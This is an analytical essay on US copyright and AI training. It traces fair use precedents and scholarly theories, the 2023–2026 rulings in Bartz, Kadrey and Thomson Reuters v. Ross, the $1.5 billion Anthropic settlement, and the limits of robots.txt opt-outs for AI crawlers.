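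The court distinguished a use that takes over the market for the copied work from one that lets the copier sell "works of the same type", so Accolade's competition with Sega did not matter. AI developers can cite that distinction when authors complain that a model's output competes with their books. Other parts of the opinion help authors. The court saw no evidence that Accolade had tried to avoid doing its own creative work. It also gave Sega's programs less protection than "more traditional literary works", because nobody could examine the programs' unprotected parts without copying them, while anyone can learn the ideas in a novel by reading it.

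The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result for ordinary writing in *A. V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (2009). The company ran Turnitin, a service that compares students' papers with the web and with earlier papers to detect plagiarism. About 7,000 institutions used it, and students submitted some 125,000 papers a day. Two high schools gave a zero to anyone who did not submit work through Turnitin, and they chose to have the service keep the papers for future comparisons. Three students wrote on their papers that they objected to the papers being kept. Turnitin kept them anyway, and the students sued.

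The papers were unpublished, included fiction and poetry, and went into the database whole. The court still found fair use, calling Turnitin's use of the papers "completely unrelated to expressive content". It noted that no employee had read them. The students said the archive could spoil the market for selling essays to other students, but they testified that they would never sell one that way because it would be cheating. The court added that Turnitin would only suppress demand for secondhand essays, not replace them.

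Search engines had usually defended themselves by pointing out that owners could opt out, but the students' objections made no difference. Disregarding objections makes sense for plagiarism software, because otherwise anyone who planned to sell an essay could keep it out of the database. But the same rule means that a company whose copying is fair use can ignore an owner who objects.

### A theory of machine reading

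*Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (Sag 2009) drew the general principle from four examples: Google's cached pages, its image thumbnails, its book scanning and Turnitin. All four relied on copying whole works automatically and in bulk. Sag argued that copyright owners control only the communication of their original expression to the public. In support, Sag pointed out that copyright leaves ideas free, that a work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original, and that courts refuse to base infringement claims on unpublished drafts. If nobody receives the expression, the copy cannot substitute for the work.

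Sag wanted courts to apply the principle through fair use instead of creating a separate defense. A non-expressive use would count as highly transformative under the first factor and as causing no relevant harm under the fourth. He made an exception for software, because people ordinarily use a program for what it does, not for its expression.

He also estimated that clearing the rights to the books Google wanted to scan would have cost between $1 billion and $10 billion before anyone received a royalty. He concluded that a cheap opt-out such as robots.txt should count in the copier's favor, so the theory in its original form gave some weight to letting owners refuse.

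Sag and his colleagues presented the theory to courts in briefs they wrote for scholars who analyze texts by computer. In *The Authors Guild, Inc. et al v. Hathitrust et al*, the library case, scholars argued that copying books for data mining and other non-expressive purposes should be fair use. On his website, Sag credits the 2009 article with supplying a framework that courts used in the book cases. But the Second Circuit based those decisions on transformative purpose, so the theory is better understood as an explanation of the rulings than as their holding. In *Non-Expressive Use*, Sag says he extended the subject to machine learning in a 2019 article.

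James Grimmelmann, another law professor, was more uneasy about this pattern. In his 2016 paper *Copyright for Literate Robots*, he wrote that copyright law had come to hold "almost by accident" that reading by computers does not count. Courts looked closely at copying for human readers and quickly approved copying for machines. He compared two news-monitoring services. Meltwater scraped articles from 162,000 websites and lost its fair use case in 2013. TVEyes recorded broadcasts from 1,400 stations and won in 2014. Grimmelmann thought the facts were uncomfortably close, but one judge had seen Meltwater as a service for human readers and the other had seen TVEyes as an essentially automated operation. In 2018 an appeals court ruled against TVEyes over the feature that let its customers watch the clips.

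Grimmelmann also recalled the player piano. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that perforated piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in a song, because only a machine could read them. The next year Congress gave composers rights over mechanical copies but let anyone make them under a compulsory license. Although the roll was made for a machine, people listened to the music it produced. A language model's training data raises the same difficulty, since people read what the model writes.

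### Patterns or expression

Benjamin Sobel, a researcher at Harvard, made this objection in 2017, when language models still wrote badly. In his article *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*, he argued that fair use might not protect programs that learn to produce prose or music. He told Intellectual Property Watch that the most pressing copyright question concerned AI readers rather than AI authors (De Geyter 2017).

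*Comments of Benjamin L. W. Sobel* (2019) explained the distinction with examples. A face recognition program may train on copyrighted photographs, but this use is non-expressive because the program learns the shape of people's faces, which no photographer created. A program that trains on songs in order to compose new ones succeeds only if it learns what makes the songs appealing, including their protected expression. Its music would probably be cheaper to license, so it could push composers out of parts of the business, such as background music. Sobel called uses of this second kind "market-encroaching".

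He thought fair use handled them badly whichever way courts ruled. A ruling against developers could stop useful research or drive it abroad, and a ruling for them could divert earnings from the writers whose work trained the programs. He wanted policymakers to encourage paid uses and discussed a levy as one option, like the one Congress placed on digital audio recorders in 1992.

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey took the other side in *Fair Learning*, arguing that a machine learning system usually copies expression only to learn from the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. A system that learns to recognize stop signs doesn't need the photographer's choice of lighting, and one that generates language needs to learn how people ordinarily put words together.

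The stop sign example is convincing, but the argument is harder to make for language. A writer's copyright mainly protects the order of words in a sentence, so a system that studies word order is studying expression. The best answer is that a well-trained model keeps what millions of sentences have in common, not what any one writer added. This is truer of some models than others, because some also memorize passages.

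Lemley and Casey pointed out that people, too, often copy expression only to learn the ideas in it. In *Unfair Learning*, Atkinson (2025) later used this comparison against AI companies, arguing that if learning excuses their copying, it should excuse everyone's, and people could then use almost any copyrighted work without paying. Sag (2024) himself considered whether generative AI is a non-expressive use at all.

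### From university datasets to commercial models

Computer scientists were meanwhile copying more and more material, and their papers rarely discussed copyright. Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, stresses that training on large datasets began at universities, not AI companies. Researchers there found that models improved as the data grew.

The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues gathered from the web and paid people online to label. In 2012 a University of Toronto team trained a model on 1.2 million of these pictures, and its success persuaded much of the field to adopt the same method. The team wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve its results.

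ImageNet's operators state on their website that they do not own the pictures, and they offer them only for non-commercial research and education. Researchers must also agree to protect Princeton and Stanford against legal claims, including claims over copyrighted images.

Companies copied the method without such limits. In 2015 researchers in Toronto and at MIT released BookCorpus, a dataset of 11,038 books copied from the web. Google used it to train the language model BERT, and OpenAI used it to train the first GPT. The Authors Guild criticized Google's use of the books in 2016. R Street's *Comment on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* noted that the original dataset was no longer publicly available, but by then other researchers had built on it.

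The largest source was Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Like a search engine, it relies on fair use and its crawler obeys robots.txt, but it sends no visitors to the sites it copies. Website owners who allowed the crawler could not know who would use the archive or for what.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists about 499 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, of which 410 billion came from a filtered version of Common Crawl. OpenAI sampled some of its smaller sources more heavily, so Common Crawl made up only 60 percent of the text sampled in training. Another 16 percent came from two collections of books that the paper describes only as "internet-based". In a 2024 study of Common Crawl, the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on some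 version of it.

Other collections had less in common with the old cases. In 2020 Shawn Presser, a programmer, released Books3, which held the text of 196,640 books from a pirate library. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, included it in a larger public dataset. In the earlier cases, Accolade had copied game cartridges it bought, and Google had scanned books it borrowed from libraries. Google's image search had copied some infringing pictures, but no court had considered a book collection that came from pirates.

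In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, published links to 5.85 billion images, with captions it had found through Common Crawl. Developers had to download the pictures themselves, so LAION did not have to distribute copies. The company Stability AI used part of this dataset for its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

Lee reads the history of university research as evidence that training has a transformative purpose, because researchers needed large datasets to make the technology work at all. That history is good evidence that they were not copying books to sell them, but much weaker evidence about market harm, and ImageNet's terms treated commercial use separately. Lee accepts that training could fail the fair use test in some cases, for example if a model routinely reproduces the works it was trained on.

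### OpenAI answers the Patent Office

On October 30, 2019, before GPT-3 existed, the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published a list of questions about AI and intellectual property. One was whether existing law adequately addressed the legality of training on large volumes of copyrighted material.

OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence* answered that training is fair use under current law. The company described GPT-2, which it had trained on more than 8 million documents from the internet, and went through the four factors:

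- Training is highly transformative, because authors write for people and the program only learns patterns.
- The nature of the works rarely matters much.
- Copying whole works is reasonable because models improve with more data, and the public cannot read the copies.
- Authors lose no audience when a machine consumes their work.

OpenAI called *Authors Guild v. Google* perhaps its most compelling precedent and also relied on *HathiTrust*, *Perfect 10* and *Kelly*. It cited Sag and Grimmelmann for the idea that non-expressive copying does not count as reading. It argued that its case was stronger than the precedents because search tools increase access to particular works, whereas a model learns from all the works and generates "entirely novel media".

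One of the main reasons the search engines won was that they guided people to the original. That reason does not apply under this argument, because a model with no connection to any particular work sends nobody to the author of one. OpenAI was right that such a model is less likely to replace a specific book, but the earlier cases did not involve machines that produce new works for the same readers.

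OpenAI also cited Sobel's point that copyright treats machines as "too dumb to count as readers" and his warning about the damage a ruling against training could do. It did not mention his conclusion that fair use might not cover programs that generate language, such as GPT-2. It acknowledged that AI might threaten authors' livelihoods but argued that taxes and redistribution would deal with this better than copyright.

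OpenAI listed robots.txt, an existing opt-out, along with trespass and contract claims, as options for website owners who did not want to be copied. But in a footnote it took no position on whether these tools should apply to scraping for AI training.

### Whether anyone decided

The record shows deliberation about the law, not just an assumption by developers that it was on their side. The Authors Guild had complained in 2016, Sobel had set out the main objection in 2017, and ImageNet's operators had written copyright terms. The USPTO put the question to the public in 2019. Sobel's response also pointed to new laws on data analysis in Japan and the European Union, and Singapore passed one in 2021, so an open decision was possible.

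The answers to the USPTO also show that developers and their allies knew the question was unsettled. CCIA and Internet Association, two technology trade groups, said no new law was needed but wanted the agency to state clearly that fair use permits AI systems to ingest copyrighted works. Engine, which represents startups, argued that existing law allowed training. R Street, a think tank, called the law ambiguous and warned that this hurt small firms most because they could not afford long lawsuits. OpenAI complained of a "lack of case law on point" and asked for an authoritative answer.

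By the end of 2022, no US authority had settled whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. The US Patent and Trademark Office can advise on copyright policy but does not decide what counts as fair use, and Congress had passed no law on training. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 over the training of a legal research tool, but no court had ruled on fair use in that case, and no US court had ruled on a generative model.

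One practical reason for the delay was that the programs of 2017 could not have replaced anyone's novel or song, so an author who sued then would have struggled to prove harm. Justice Blackmun had warned of the same problem in *Sony*. By the time the evidence of harm improved, developers had already built their systems assuming they could copy.

### What rested on the assumption by 2022

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, began charging for Copilot, a programming assistant trained on public code, in June 2022. Stability AI raised $101 million that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The developers of the models behind these products had chosen their data, computers and staff expecting not to need licenses for most of the text and pictures.

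In 2022, research gave developers a new reason to collect more text. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion. Chinchilla outperformed much larger models that had trained on less text.

OpenAI had explained in its comment that losing one work would barely affect a model, but a ruling that training infringes copyright would remove so many works that quality would fall significantly. Developers therefore could not easily do without authors as a group, although each author had little to bargain with.

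A rule change would also have come too late for some of the copying. Developers generally cannot remove one book's influence from a finished model without retraining it, and copies of the datasets had spread to people the original collectors did not know. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. A court could still order the company to stop training on the pictures but could not retrieve every copy of the model.

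## Training on copyrighted works in the US courts, 2023–2026

From late 2022, programmers, artists, authors and newspapers sued the companies that had trained models on their work. The developers argued, much as OpenAI had in its 2019 comment to the Patent Office, that *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) made this kind of copying fair use. But judges could not simply apply that ruling, because the Supreme Court had since decided two fair use cases, one more favorable to fair use than the other.

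### Two rulings on purpose

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java code when it copied them into Android, its smartphone system. Google had copied the lines so that programmers who knew Java could write for phones without learning new commands. AI developers like the Court's reasoning that Google, though it copied the lines exactly, used them to build something new. They also like its instruction that judges weigh the public benefits of copying against the money the owner is likely to lose.

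*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) helps copyright owners. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration and then fifteen more pictures from the portrait. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on a commemorative cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning. Seven justices held that this was not enough, because the photograph and the print had both served as a portrait of Prince for a magazine story about him, and the foundation had charged for its version. When two works share nearly the same purpose and the copier's use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against fair use unless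 the copier has another good reason for copying.

Before *Warhol*, many lower courts treated a new meaning or message as nearly decisive. Since then, judges have had to identify the particular use and compare its purpose with that of the original. The Court ruled only on the magazine license and did not decide whether a museum could hang the prints.

Whether AI training has a different purpose from the copied work depends on how generally the judge describes that purpose. A developer copies a novel to find statistical patterns in language, which is nothing like a novelist's purpose. But it uses those patterns to build a machine that writes things for people to read, which is quite close to a novelist's purpose. *Warhol* gives judges no rule for choosing between the two descriptions, and much of the disagreement among the later rulings comes from that choice.

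In 2024 the Second Circuit, which had approved Google's book scanning, ruled against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that scanned printed books and lent out the digital copies, one reader at a time for each printed copy it held. The court held that this was not fair use because people read the scans for the same reason they read the books. The Archive lent out the whole text, whereas Google had shown its users only a few lines.

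### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models in the same week of June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including Books3. Later it bought millions of printed books, many secondhand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It meant to keep all these files permanently in a central library, and it trained models on selections from them. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work.

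Judge William Alsup treated the copying as several separate uses:

- Training was fair use, and he called it "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer, and thought it would be unthinkable to charge such a reader each time a remembered book helped with a new one.
- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and had destroyed, and the company did not share the scans with outsiders.
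- Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Buying a copy later did not undo the original download, though it might reduce the damages.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, then gave up and downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative, because people use Llama to edit emails, translate and write sketches, which they can't do with a novel. He ruled for Meta but warned that this did not mean its training was lawful, only that the authors had made the wrong arguments and offered no evidence for the right one.

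Leval had focused on how much text Google made available to the public rather than how much it copied, and both judges drew on this reasoning to accept the copying of whole books. Alsup compared the filters that Anthropic placed between Claude and its users to Google's limits on snippets. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' own expert could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The fair use defense would have been much weaker before either judge if the models had reproduced whole chapters.

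Leval's opinion did not deal with pirated sources, since Google had borrowed its books from libraries. Alsup treated acquiring the books as a separate use. He doubted that any company could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, even if it immediately used the file for training and then deleted it. Chhabria thought the download had to be judged by its purpose, training, which he considered transformative. Piracy could still matter if the downloads had helped the pirate sites, but he saw no evidence of that. He left open a separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of the books to other people while downloading them.

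Alsup's approach fits *Warhol* better, because it looks at each use. It also seems to create better incentives, since Chhabria's rule would let a company with a good enough purpose use books without buying them. But Alsup's approach gives authors little when a developer obtains books legally. A secondhand paperback costs a few dollars, and none of that goes to the author.

### Market dilution

The judges disagreed most sharply about competition. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that Claude would flood the market with rival books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. Two days later, Chhabria called the comparison inapt because teaching a child does not create a product that lets one person generate countless books with very little effort. He pointed out that no earlier fair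 use case had involved such a product.

Chhabria's alternative was market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-written works in the same genre can harm the copied works even if none of them infringes. In a hypothetical example, a romance writer sells 10,000 books a year. A model trained on her novels and thousands of others helps people publish hundreds of new romances a month, and her sales fall to 6,000. If none of the new books copies her prose, the 4,000 lost sales count as market harm under the dilution theory but not under the usual analysis. Chhabria thought famous authors would probably keep their readers, but an unknown mystery writer might never get noticed. He also thought authors with good evidence would often win on this theory, though the authors in his case had barely raised it.

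The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view in its May 2025 report on training. Following *Warhol*, it treated transformative use as a matter of degree. Training a model for research, or for a task that doesn't replace the works, would be near the fair end. Training it to produce works that resemble and compete with those in its training data would be near the other end. The Office rejected the argument that training is always non-expressive, because a language model learns how writers choose and arrange words over whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". It adopted the dilution theory while conceding that this was uncharted territory. It also cited *Campbell*, the rap parody case, under which courts ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did.

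That question matters because the harm is hard to prove. Taking the romance writer's novels out of the training data would barely change the model, and the flood would still come, so no single author can show that copying her books caused her losses. If courts consider the copying of all authors' works together, the harm becomes visible, but each plaintiff then recovers for harm caused almost entirely by the use of other people's books.

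On September 1, 2026, the government took the opposite position in a filing to the New York court that is hearing the consolidated cases against OpenAI. In the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), government lawyers argue that training on written works is fair use. They draw most heavily on Leval's opinion in the Google case, on *Google v. Oracle* and *Campbell*, and on Alsup's ruling. They reject Chhabria's discussion of dilution, which was not necessary to his decision, and deny that the Copyright Office's similar view deserves any deference. (The President had dismissed the head of the Office the day after it released the report, and she was challenging her removal.)

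The Department mainly argues that courts must judge each use separately. It says training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot substitute for a book. If the finished model gives someone an infringing text, the owner can sue over that text. Competition from a text that does not infringe, the Department argues, harms only the author's position in a genre, which nobody owns. On this point the government lawyers quote a 2026 article by Edward Lee, the law professor who had told the Senate that training has a transformative purpose. They give the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. On Chhabria's reasoning, they say, she would have owed Hemingway's estate for everything she published.

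The best reply to the dilution argument is that copyright does not protect a genre, and older cases support it. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, Judge Leval did not count a sale lost when a student finds a date in a snippet, because copyright does not protect facts. In *Sega*, the Ninth Circuit accepted competition with "works of the same type". Counting dilution as harm would let an author suppress competition from books that take nothing she owns.

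The claim that training and output are entirely separate uses is weaker. Leval analyzed search, snippets and library copies one by one, as the Department says, but he approved the scanning because of the service it made possible, and he warned that different output could change the result. Developers train models in order to use them, so if a developer can point to useful outputs to show that training is transformative, it seems odd to forbid the author to point to harmful ones. Separating the uses can also hurt developers. Alsup separated them when he approved Anthropic's training but rejected its fair use defense for the pirated library.

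The Department also argues, on policy grounds, that if training required licenses, only the largest technology companies might be able to pay, and the fees would mostly go to publishers with big archives. Amazon and Microsoft raised a similar worry in 2009 about Google's agreement over scanned books. The Department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be workable.

### The $1.5 billion agreement

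Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over pirated books, and in July 2025 he allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners. The class eventually covered 482,460 works. Damages would have been about $362 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per work, and about $72 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. The parties agreed to settle that August. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September and later retired.

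Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the main terms and the response to them:

- Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before legal fees and costs, and none of it goes back to the company. According to Silicon Canals, it pays in four installments, which began with $300 million in October 2025 and end in September 2027.
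- The class covers only listed books that had an ISBN or an Amazon identification number and that their owners had registered with the Copyright Office in time. Owners who had not registered get nothing, and they keep whatever claims they had.
- Owners give up claims over Anthropic's past downloading, copying and training. They keep any claim about what Claude produces, and any claim about conduct from August 25, 2025 onward.
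- By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. The court received 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works.

Judge Chin rejected the Google agreement in 2011 largely because it would have licensed the future use of books whose copyright owners stayed silent. The Anthropic agreement avoids that problem because it covers only past conduct. It also pays $3,000 a book, compared with the $60 Google had offered. But it grants no licenses, so it does not create a lawful way to buy training rights in bulk.

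Anthropic paid because of where it got the files. Some news reports mistakenly presented the payment as the price of training on books, which Alsup had held was lawful. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal sets no precedent, and Alsup's fair use ruling binds no other court. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed, so the settlement is not quite final.

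### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the first appeals court to rule on AI training, in a case about a legal search tool rather than a chatbot. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of each point of law in a judicial opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarizes. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain English and receive the relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

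Ross's program had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, whose writers used Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions in about 25,000 memos. In an invented example, a headnote reads "A landlord who knows that a stair is broken must warn the tenant," and the memo asks, "Must a landlord who knows that a stair is broken warn the tenant?" Each memo also contained four to six passages from opinions, each labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the writers borrowed the Westlaw editors' matching as well as their wording. Ross converted the memos into numbers and trained its program on them.

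Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the next year, blaming the cost of the suit. Judge Stephanos Bibas first decided that a jury should hear the fair use question, but in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the court opinions the headnotes summarize. For 2,243 headnotes, he found the question so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

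The Third Circuit agreed on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the fair use reasoning in the Ross case. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training and showed its customers only public judicial opinions. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference but looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help researchers find the law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". This applies the reasoning of *Warhol*,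 which concerned a picture, to a product.

Ross relied on the book-scanning ruling, but the court distinguished that case on the facts Leval had stressed. Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. Ross's service did not send users to Westlaw, and the company hoped to replace it. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two services and set its prices in line with Westlaw's, and some law firms had already switched to Ross.

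The court distinguished *Sega*, the video game case, because Accolade could reach the unprotected parts of Sega's programs only by copying them. Ross already had the opinions and could have written its own questions from them. According to MLex, Judge Bove had raised this point at the hearing in June. Ross used the headnotes because doing so was quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

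The remaining factors were not enough for Ross to win. The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which helped Ross a little. In its petition to appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) had stressed that it used only 0.076 percent of more than 28 million headnotes, or roughly 21,000. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. Market harm also weighed against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

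Five months earlier the same court had held that a website was likely to succeed with a fair use defense for copying building standards, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported. Ross argued that this decision required the judges to rule in its favor. But those standards had become part of legally binding building codes, so people needed the exact text to know what the law required, whereas they can learn what the law requires without headnotes.

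### How far *Ross* reaches

Ross's program did not generate text, and Judge Bibas had said in 2025 that only non-generative AI was before him. The appeals court stressed the same limit. This matters because a search tool has one purpose, which a judge can easily compare with Westlaw's, while a general model writes code, letters and recipes, and no single copied work shares all those purposes. Ross also did not need the headnotes, whereas a developer of a large language model can argue that no free collection of text would work as well.

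But the same limit makes the ruling more damaging to the theory of non-expressive use, which protects copying when no reader receives the author's expression. Ross fits that description better than any chatbot, because its users never saw the headnotes, yet it lost. Sag made this objection to Bibas's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). He found the conclusion puzzling, since Bibas had accepted that the output contained none of the headnotes. He also noted that Bibas had not considered the plagiarism software case or the two book-search cases, which found similar copying to be fair use.

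The best answer to Sag is that none of those services competed with the works it copied. Turnitin did not sell essays, and Google did not offer its snippets as books. The Third Circuit asked whether the copier used protected expression to build a rival product. That rule therefore fits the results of the earlier cases, though not the explanation scholars had given for them, since Sag would ask whether any protected expression reached the customer.

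Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) disputes an earlier step in the decision, the finding that the headnotes were copyrightable. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be stated in only a few ways. A short, accurate statement of a legal rule seems to fit, and editors told to stay close to the court's language have even fewer choices. If the headnotes had no protection, the court would not have reached fair use. This may be the strongest objection to the decision, but it would not help a developer that copied novels.

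On the other side, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the copyright owners' group Copyright Alliance, that a court willing to look past the training step to the product, as in this ruling, could do the same with a chatbot. Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues more broadly in the article on fair use already mentioned that the search and software cases excused copying for functions unrelated to the works' expression, whereas a generative model needs the expression itself and could not write without it. Her argument is persuasive about why developers prefer well-edited prose to lists of facts, but less so as a claim that the model keeps each author's expression, since in *Kadrey* an expert who tried hard could recover only small fragments.

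The four decisions look more consistent when set side by side:

| | *Google Books* (2015) | *Bartz* (2025) | *Kadrey* (2025) | *Ross* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the copies** | Books on loan from libraries | Purchased books, and pirated files | Pirated files | Westlaw headnotes, through a contractor |
| **What users see** | Up to three snippets per search | New text, with filters against copying | New text, with at most about 50 words from a plaintiff's book | Passages from public court opinions |
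| **Purpose the court found** | Giving information about books | Learning from books to write new text | Building a tool for many tasks | Finding the law, as Westlaw does |
| **Market harm** | Some lost sales, not significant | None that copyright protects against | Possibly large, but no evidence | A direct substitute for Westlaw |
| **Result** | Fair use | Fair use, except for the pirated library | Fair use on this record | Not fair use |

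Google and Meta won, but Ross lost even though its users saw the least of the copied work. Ross was the only one of the three selling the same service as the owner of the work it copied.

### Licenses that create a market

A developer that wins on the purpose of its use may still face the argument that it deprived authors of license fees. James Gibson, a law professor, explained in a 2007 article, *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, how the law can come to require such fees when it did not at first, even if nobody misjudges it. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 books, and its lawyers think it has a 90 percent chance of winning on fair use. If it loses, it owes at least $750,000, so its expected loss is at least $75,000 before legal bills. The publisher offers a license for $50,000, so the developer sensibly buys it, and other developers do the same. A few years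 later, a court sees a working market in licenses, decides that unlicensed copying harms it, and rules against someone who didn't pay. The chance of winning is now lower, so more people buy licenses.

Critics object that this reasoning is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the copier had to pay one, which is what the court is supposed to decide. The Second Circuit acknowledged the problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about company scientists who photocopied journal articles. It counted the lost fees anyway, because publishers already ran a licensing system for photocopies, but tried to limit the harm to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That limit doesn't stop Gibson's loop, because each new license makes a market look more traditional.

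Courts have disagreed about whether lost fees from licensing works for AI training count as market harm in a fair use analysis. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them. Chhabria reasoned that counting them would be circular, because copyright owners are entitled to those fees only if the training is not fair use. Judge Bibas counted the effect on a possible market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold any. The Copyright Office thought that unlicensed training should be disfavored wherever licenses are available.

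Such licenses now exist. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a book that year for a three-year license to train an AI model. But the Justice Department notes that publishers can sell access to paywalled or up-to-the-minute material even if training is fair use, so a newspaper's deal is weak evidence that anyone pays for the right to train. The HarperCollins offer is better evidence, because the AI company could have bought and scanned the same books for far less. But the company was also paying to avoid lawsuits, which is how Gibson's loop begins.

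The circularity objection is right about fees for training as such. It does not apply to the harm in *Ross*, where customers left Westlaw for a rival, because copyright already gave Thomson Reuters the market for its own headnotes. A court could avoid the circularity by counting lost customers but not lost license fees. The Second Circuit did roughly this in *HathiTrust*, the library case, when it held that a lost license fee counts only if the copying substitutes for the original.

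### The cases against OpenAI

No US court has decided whether the largest chatbots could lawfully be trained on copyrighted works, and Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on November 5 that the law remained unsettled. The technology industry is watching the consolidated suits against OpenAI by the *New York Times*, authors and others. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by CCIA, one of the trade groups that told the Patent Office no new law was needed, calls them the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

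Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the cases against OpenAI in Manhattan. The rulings from California and the Third Circuit don't bind him, but he must follow the Second Circuit's decisions. Those include Leval's Google Books opinion, which helps OpenAI, and the Internet Archive decision, which helps the *Times* if the models reproduce its articles, as it alleges they can. Two others, *Texaco* and *HathiTrust*, deal with license fees. If he decides that training has a purpose of its own, he must disregard the fees under *HathiTrust*. If he decides that a chatbot answering questions about the news serves the same purpose as a newspaper, he can count them under *Texaco*, and the *Times* can point to the license it sold to Amazon in 2025.

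## Web crawling for AI and the limits of opting out, 2023–2026

Lawsuits over AI training take years, and in the meantime website owners who object have had to rely mainly on robots.txt, a file they can use to ask crawlers to stay away. Judges in the search engine cases accepted copying without permission partly because website owners could easily opt out and partly because search engines sent them visitors. AI companies kept the opt-out for their own crawlers but sent websites far fewer visitors.

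### Names instead of purposes

In August 2023 OpenAI announced that site owners could use robots.txt to keep out GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training data. Google introduced a similar control, Google-Extended, the next month. Suppose a local newspaper added these lines that October:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The newspaper has refused OpenAI's training crawler and told Google not to train its Gemini models on the articles. A robots.txt rule can only name a robot and list addresses, so a company that wants to let owners refuse one use and accept another must invent a name for each use. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search index, and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks about. Google-Extended is a label, not a separate crawler. Googlebot still copies the newspaper's pages for search, and Google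 checks the label to decide what else it will do with them.

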